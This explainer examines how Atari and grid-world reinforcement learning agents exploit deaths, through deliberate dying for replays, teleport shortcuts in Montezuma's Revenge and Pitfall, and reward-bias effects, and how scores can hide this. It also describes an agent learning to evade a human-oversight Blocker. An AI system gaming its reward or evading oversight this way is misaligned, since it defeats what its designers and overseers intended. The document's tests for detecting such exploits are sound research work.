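*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested agents that learn from expert demonstrations in small grid worlds. A second network scores how closely each of the agent's steps resembles the expert's, and a formula turns that score into the agent's reward. Depending on the formula, the rewards can be always positive, always negative or of either sign, which the paper calls neutral.

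Agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment and kept going until the time limit, because each step gave them more reward. Negative rewards worked well in two environments, Empty and DoorKey, where the agent can end an episode early, and so avoid more negative reward, only by completing the task.

The results changed in environments where an agent can end an episode without completing the task. In GoToDoor, agents with negative rewards did this, so they had shorter episodes than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

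Life-loss termination turns an Atari game into an environment of this second kind, because every death becomes another way to end the episode. The experiment therefore supports the warning against combining a per-step penalty with life-loss termination. But ALE games are longer and more complex, and no experiment seems to have measured the effect in them.

In the few Atari games that take points away, agents don't die deliberately to stop the losses. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes a DQN agent that started its training games from positions saved during human play. In Private Eye, it collected nearby rewards and dodged fast-moving objects that would have taken away points. In Tennis and Double Dunk, Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent can avoid losing points by doing nothing. Dying is one of several ways to stop losing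 points, and other ways were easier to learn in these games.

### Death and curiosity

Agents trained on curiosity alone tend to avoid dying instead. Burda and colleagues trained agents without the game's points or an end-of-episode signal, and rewarded each agent for the error in its predictions of what would happen next. Such an agent has a reason to avoid a death only if what follows is easy to predict.

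Dying usually works against an agent trained only on curiosity, because a game over returns it to the beginning, which it has seen many times and can predict well. Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying for this reason. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball breaks them, which gives the agent more to be curious about, and losing the last life restores the familiar starting wall. The agent therefore kept the ball in play and scored points as a by-product, although it received no reward for points and no penalty for deaths.

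The argument applies most directly to the last life, because losing an earlier life in Breakout doesn't reset the wall. Burda and colleagues don't report whether their agents were more careful with the last life than with the others.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes instead from the same fact that an agent has no strong incentive to explore carefully, because losing an Atari game only moves it back to the starting state. For an agent that trains on novelty, though, being moved back is itself a loss, which deters it most when it has made a lot of progress and hardly at all near the start of the game.

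Curiosity could also make a death attractive, because a death can be an unusual event. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues plotted the exploration bonus over an episode of Montezuma's Revenge. Several of the peaks came when the agent lost a life, and others when it narrowly escaped an enemy. After collecting all the points it could reliably get, the agent often kept taking risks, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such situations stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

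None of this shows that the agent died on purpose. The bonus for a particular death should wear off as the agent repeats it, just as the bonus for the opening screens does. A bonus based on predicting the next screen could last longer if the outcome is random. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw an agent with such a bonus move back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take the agent across the boundary, so the prediction error never went away. If a game placed the player somewhere random after each death, an agent could in principle collect the same kind of bonus by dying.

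### Transport

Many games move the player after a death, sometimes to where the player needs to go. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the key is a long way from the doors, which are near the starting point. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) explains that a player who dies returns to where he entered the room, or to the starting point if he dies in the first room, and keeps any keys he has collected. The player can therefore take the key, die on purpose and reappear near the doors with the key.

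Discounting makes this shortcut more attractive. With γ = 0.99, if walking back takes 150 steps and dying takes 30, a reward of 1 for opening the door is worth about 0.22 to an agent that walks and 0.74 to one that dies. The lost life adds little to the agent's discounted return. Roderick and colleagues found this kind of situation hard to imagine, although a perfect player might still prefer to walk back and save the life.

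The evidence that agents use the shortcut is indirect. The same paper compares agents in the normal game and in a version that ends after one death, where the agent has to carry the key all the way back. In the one-life version, Double DQN and an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar screens never left the first room, while the paper's own agent, which plans over a rough map of the rooms, found five more. In the normal game, the agent with the bonus found between 7 and 10 rooms, and the original version of that agent, by Bellemare and colleagues, found 15.

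The agents that depend on the bonus therefore do far worse without extra lives. The researchers attribute this to a flaw in the bonus, which treats the player's position and the presence of the key as independent. As a result, walking back through familiar places with the key earns a smaller bonus than staying near where the key was, and dying lets the agent skip that walk.

However, the researchers ran each of their own experiments only once because they had limited computing resources, and they didn't count deaths after the agent picked up the key. The deaths may also have been accidental. An agent that takes the key and then walks into the skull by accident still returns to the starting point with the key, and only needs to learn the short route from there to a door. The agent trained from saved human positions shows how easily that could happen, since it learned to climb the ladder and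 fetch the key but not to avoid monsters. Its researchers attribute the failure to avoid monsters mostly to the game's lack of negative rewards.

The treatment of lives in training determines whether an agent can learn the shortcut:

| Training setting | After a death with the key | Can the agent learn to die for the transport? |
|---|---|---|
| Game-over termination | Starting point, key kept | Yes, because the reward for the door counts towards the fatal step |
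| Life-loss termination, game continues | Starting point, key kept | No, but it can benefit from accidental deaths |
| Life-loss termination, game restarts | New game, key lost | No |

This may partly explain why Bellemare and colleagues' agent scored about eight times as much in Montezuma's Revenge without the life-loss signal. They don't report how the agent got from the key to the door, so the connection is a guess.

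*Go-Explore* (2019) takes the opposite view of Montezuma's Revenge. Its method keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and explores further from them. The paper ends episodes at a lost life in this game because it considers a death "a strict waste of time" that returns the agent to a location it has already seen. The location is not new, but the archive also records which keys the agent holds, so the starting point with the key is a different entry from the starting point without it. An agent that dies after taking the key can reach this new entry without walking back.

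In Pitfall, the same researchers did let episodes continue after a lost life, because they saw that dying could teleport the agent across a room. Each room is one screen of the game's jungle. If the agent enters a room from the right and dies soon afterwards, the game puts it back at the left side, beyond any hazards in the middle. An agent moving left can therefore die deliberately to get past a room that it can't cross safely.

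An agent that trains on points alone would rarely have a reason to learn this shortcut. Positive rewards in Pitfall are so rare that Burda and colleagues' agents found none, with or without random network distillation. The shortcut matters more for a method like Go-Explore, which looks for new places and can count reaching the far side of a room as progress before scoring any points.

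## Evaluating an agent: what scores hide and how to find deliberate deaths

Most Atari papers report an average score for each game, and an agent that dies on purpose can score highly. To judge whether deliberate deaths contributed to a score, a reader needs to know how the researchers trained and tested the agent, and preferably where it died.

### A shared way of measuring

When Machado and colleagues surveyed the field in 2017, researchers were ending episodes, adding randomness and averaging scores in so many ways that many published comparisons were misleading. The survey recommends one protocol:

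- Training episodes end only when the game is over, and the learner gets no information about lives.
- The game uses sticky actions, with a probability of 0.25 at each frame.
- The reported score is the average of the last 100 training episodes before the agent reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. There is no separate test phase.

Machado and colleagues left out lives because they thought a general agent should rely on as little game-specific information as possible, and they doubted that the life-loss signal helps. That doubt now looks weaker, since the signal has raised scores in most of the games where researchers have compared training with and without it. The argument about generality doesn't depend on scores, and the Farama Foundation currently also advises leaving out lives.

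An agent can learn to die deliberately under game-over termination, and the protocol doesn't discourage this. Machado and colleagues note a broader form of this problem, in which some agents maximise their score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" introduced sticky actions because the emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the start always give the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The Brute, a program tested in the paper, does this by storing the sequences it has tried and following the best one. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points without sticky actions and 308 with them, while DQN fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

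An agent could memorise a well-timed death in the same way. Starting each game with a random number of no-ops doesn't prevent this, because the rest of the game stays deterministic. Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game where a perfectly timed sequence can exploit a bug. Sticky actions disrupt exact timing, but they rarely delay an action for long. The chance of a delay of four frames or more is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 per cent, so an agent can still learn to die on purpose if it has a few frames of leeway.

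Averaging scores over training episodes reveals unstable learning. Machado and colleagues also tested Sarsa(λ), an older learning method, with hand-designed image features. In Centipede it averaged about 15,600 points at 100 million frames but 1,189 at 200 million. Reporting only the best version of the agent would have given a score near the higher figure.

Papers that follow this advice on lives may depart from the rest of it. *Beyond The Rainbow* used sticky actions, but it tested BTR on 100 games after every million frames and reported the best test result, which it describes as standard practice. It let games run for up to 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, while the survey's benchmark stopped them after five minutes.

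### What a Road Runner score leaves out

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Papers often write a human-normalised score of 1, which matches the human reference, as 100 per cent. For Road Runner, the usual references are 11.5 points for random play and 7,845 for the human. *Atari-5* (2022) lists this pair, and *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces it from the original DQN paper. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses it.

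The A3C agent in the 2016 paper on count-based exploration averaged 36,933.62 points in Road Runner after 200 million frames. Its human-normalised score is

(36,933.62 − 11.5) / (7,845 − 11.5) = 36,922.12 / 7,833.5 ≈ 4.71

or 471 per cent. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives different references, 200 for random play and 6,878 for the human, and with these the same agent reaches 550 per cent. The two pairs probably come from games that started in different positions. Machado and colleagues describe tests that begin partway through a human's game, and warn that scores from different starting points are not comparable.

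The table uses the more common pair. The Rainbow score comes from a comparison in *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

| Agent in Road Runner | Points | Human-normalised | What the score covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, as first published | 18,257 | 233% | 30 games with the best network | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
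| A3C | 36,934 | 471% | Average after 200 million frames | Count-based exploration paper |
| DQN, retrained | 42,028 | 536% | Last 100 training games, five runs | Machado and colleagues |
| DQN, faster version | 46,873 | 598% | Best of all test periods | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
| Rainbow | 62,041 | 792% | 200 million frames of training | *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* |
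| BTR | 579,800 | 7,401% | Best of all tests | *Beyond The Rainbow* |

The three DQN scores differ by a factor of 2.6, although the basic algorithm is the same. Every agent in the table scores more than twice as much as the human, and none of the scores shows whether the agent left Level 1.

The scoring rules give a rough idea of what an agent could earn there. Seventeen piles of birdseed in a row are worth 5,500 + 7 × 1,000 = 12,500 points, so an agent that ate that many on each of three lives would earn 37,500 points, slightly more than A3C's average, without reaching Level 2. This is only a possibility, because nobody seems to have published the number of piles in Level 1 or in the part that a player replays after a death.

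BTR's score is harder to explain this way. Reaching it would take almost 200 piles in a row on each of three lives, and an expert gets through a level in about 50 seconds. BTR therefore probably got past Level 1, unless it earned extra lives or found other points it could collect repeatedly.

None of this shows that A3C used the exploit. The count-based exploration paper's list of score exploits concerns agents that explore by occasionally taking random actions, whereas A3C samples each action from its policy's probabilities. The paper does not report this agent's deaths or levels in Road Runner.

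A score that stops improving is also weak evidence of deliberate deaths. In the runs by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 41,918 points in Road Runner at 100 million frames and 42,028 at 200 million. An agent stuck in a local optimum could produce that plateau, but plateaus were common in these runs, with DQN improving significantly over the same period in only 18 of the 60 games.

Combining games removes even more information. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* describes a capped score that counts anything above the human reference as 100 per cent, which would give all six agents in the table the same Road Runner score. Without a cap, one game can strongly affect the mean. BTR's mean over 60 games is 21.57, and Road Runner contributes 1.23 of that. BTR's median would stay the same if its Road Runner score were halved. The review also argues that the human reference is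 too low to support claims of superhuman play, and proposes using human world records instead.

### Choices that hide or reveal deliberate deaths

**Training on single lives and testing on full games.** If an agent trained with life-loss termination doesn't deliberately die to get a replay in full test games, that isn't evidence of how it would have behaved after training with game-over termination.

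The opposite combination can hide an exploit the agent has learned. In the earlier two-level example, dying four times before going on earned 13,000 points, while going straight on earned 5,000. If the test starts at the end of Level 1 and stops at the first death, the agent that dies on purpose gets 0 points and the other gets 1,000. The test therefore reverses the ranking and leaves out the points that made dying worthwhile.

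**Scoring each life separately** has another problem besides the logging error described earlier: it makes a deliberate death look like the ordinary end of an episode. In the same example, the agent that dies on purpose scores 0, 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 and 4,000 points in its five lives, and the other agent scores 1,000 in each. Unless the level in which each life ended is also recorded, the higher scores just look like better play.

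**Keeping the best network.** An agent that stops dying on purpose before it has mastered Level 2 will score lower for a while. If training ends during that time, the best-scoring network will be an earlier one that still dies on purpose, so the published score would describe behavior the agent had begun to abandon.

Reporting the best of many test scores also inflates the result. In the faster DQN's 30 Road Runner test games, the standard deviation was about 7,000 points, so an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 700. If a researcher runs 200 such tests of an agent that never improves, the best score is expected to be about 1,900 points above the agent's true average. Machado and colleagues recommend testing the chosen network again in new games, which removes this bias but still gives a score for only one moment in training.

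The time limit on a game can determine the score of an agent that repeats a cycle. Suppose an agent in Q\*bert gains 500 points every ten seconds without running out of lives. It scores 15,000 points in five minutes and 90,000 in 30. Normalized with the usual reference scores of 163.9 for random play and 13,455 for a human, these scores are 112 and 676 per cent. Testing an agent under both limits can therefore help detect such a cycle, although a skilled agent that rarely dies also scores more when it has more time.

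### Five tests, from cheapest to most expensive

A log of full test games should record the time, score, level, position and number of lives left at each death. The ALE reports the lives, but a researcher usually has to find the level and position in the console's memory or on the screen. The count-based exploration paper used memory in this way to track the agent's room in Montezuma's Revenge, without giving the agent access to it. In Road Runner the life counter falls late, so the log should also cover the preceding few seconds.

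Ordinary failures should cluster around hazards. Deliberate deaths are more likely at a place the agent can pass safely, just before a harder part, and on any life but the last. The log should also record how often the agent reaches that place and survives, because thirty deaths there are weak evidence of deliberate deaths if the agent passed it 3,000 times.

Plotting the death rate against the reward over training can help find deliberate deaths. In a game with three lives and no time limit, every game has three deaths, so the rate has to be measured per frame or within one level. As an agent gets better at surviving, its games get longer, so deaths per frame usually fall while the reward rises. If both rise together, the agent may be gaining from its deaths.

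Saunders and colleagues saw this with the first version of their Blocker. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had found a new way to die for a replay: it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that the Blocker presumably failed to recognise. The death rate had also jumped a few times earlier, but the reward fell each time, so the researchers treated those deaths as Blocker failures, not an exploit.

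An agent that takes worthwhile risks, such as crossing a dangerous area to reach more points, can produce the same pattern. The plot only shows which part of training to examine more closely.

To test whether a death benefits the agent, a researcher can save the emulator's state shortly before the death and play on from it twice, once with the agent's own actions and once with a safe action forced on it. The death benefits the agent if it earns more reward in the run where it dies. Without sticky actions, the researcher can also recreate the state by repeating the recorded actions from the start of the game.

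The saved state has to be early enough that the agent can still survive. In Level 1 of Road Runner, the agent can usually survive by running away from the Coyote at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues note that in Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

An agent that dies deliberately to replay part of a game should stop when it has only one life, because no replay follows. Researchers can test this by starting games from a state saved on the last life. The test only works if the agent can tell how many lives it has left. The Road Runner agent trained by Saunders and colleagues received a cropped grey image of 42 by 42 pixels, which may not have shown the lives clearly. Its network had a memory, though, so it might have learned to count deaths.

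An agent that can't tell has to treat every life the same. Let a be the value of a replay, b the value of a life in Level 2 and k the number of lives. If the agent always dies at the end of Level 1, it earns (k − 1)a from that point on, and if it always goes on, it earns kb. Dying therefore pays when

a > kb / (k − 1)

With three lives, the replay has to be worth more than 1.5 times a life in Level 2. An agent that learned this exploit would also die on its last life, so a test that only changes the starting state would miss it. The researcher would have to train some agents with one life and others with three, then compare how often they die at the suspected place. Agents with one life may be more careful everywhere, so if the deaths are deliberate, they should fall by more at that place than elsewhere.

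Saunders and colleagues discovered the trick in the corner by **watching recordings**. Watching a whole training run is impractical, since 200 million frames are about 38 days of play, but a hundred ten-second clips take only 17 minutes. The earlier tests can be used to choose the clips. Some should show the agent surviving in the same place, because an agent that is stuck or confused can also look as if it is waiting to die.

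### A forced-action test with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An agent with three lives was trained with game-over termination. In the log, it usually loses its first two lives near the end of Level 1 and passes that point on its third. Each replay of Level 1 is worth 9,000 points. Each life in Level 2 is worth 3,000, and a death there restarts Level 2.

The researcher saves 40 states of each kind in the table, each two seconds before a likely death. From each state, she runs two games to the end. In one, the agent chooses all its actions. In the other, the program first forces it past the danger, by running left in Level 1 or jumping over the pit in Level 2, and then returns control to the agent.

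| Saved state | Average further points, own actions | Average further points, forced to survive | Gain from own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Level 1, first life | 21,000 | 9,000 | +12,000 |
| End of Level 1, second life | 12,000 | 6,000 | +6,000 |
| Before a pit in Level 2, third life | 0 | 1,200 | −1,200 |

On the first life, the agent's own actions lead to two replays worth 9,000 points each and one life in Level 2 worth 3,000, for a total of 21,000. The forced agent has three lives in Level 2, worth 9,000 in total, so the agent's own actions gain 12,000 points. If the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 8,000 points, the standard error is about 1,265, and a gain of 12,000 is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the pit, dying only loses points, as expected of an ordinary failure.

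A positive gain shows that dying raises the score, but not that the agent learned to die for that reason. A clumsy agent that dies by accident at the end of Level 1 also gets to replay it. The researcher therefore counts deaths at that point in games where the agent chose its own actions. Suppose the agent dies there in 37 of 40 games on its first life and 36 of 40 on its second, but in only 4 of 40 when she runs it from states saved at the same point on its third life. A clumsy agent should die about as often on any life, so the drop suggests that the earlier deaths were deliberate.

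The test can still give false positives:

- The game may be easier on the third life, for instance if the Coyote starts further away after a death. Saved states with the Coyote at a similar distance make for a fairer comparison.
- The forced action may be a bad one. If running left takes the agent into a truck, the forced games score too little and dying looks better than it is. The researcher should try several safe actions and use the best.
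- The agent may have trained on a different quantity from the score. With γ = 0.99, a death that interrupts play for 60 steps reduces the value of everything after it to about 55 per cent, and reward clipping can change the comparison again. If dying raises the score but not the return the agent trained on, the death isn't deliberate in the sense used here.
- The researcher may have picked the place because it looked suspicious in the log. Among 20 places, one will probably pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance, so she should repeat the test on new games.

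Using the original games instead of new ones would add another bias, since she selected them because the agent died.

### Reading a paper's scores

- Find out whether the learner received a terminal flag or a penalty at a lost life, whatever name the paper gives the setting.
- Check whether the score comes from the last training games, the final network or the best one, and how many games and runs it covers.
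- See whether the standard deviation describes differences between games or between training runs. The figures in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* are for games, and those from Machado and colleagues are for runs.
- Compare the time limits and sticky-action settings before comparing scores.
- Recalculate human-normalised scores from the raw points if two papers use different references.
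- Look for scores for individual games. A capped average or a median can't show an unusually high score in Road Runner.
- Estimate how many points an agent could earn by replaying the easiest part of the game with all its lives. A score well above that is evidence against a simple replay strategy, while a lower score fits either explanation.
- Look for the levels reached, the places where the agent died, videos or saved networks. If the paper provides none of them, treat the question of deliberate deaths as open, however high the score.
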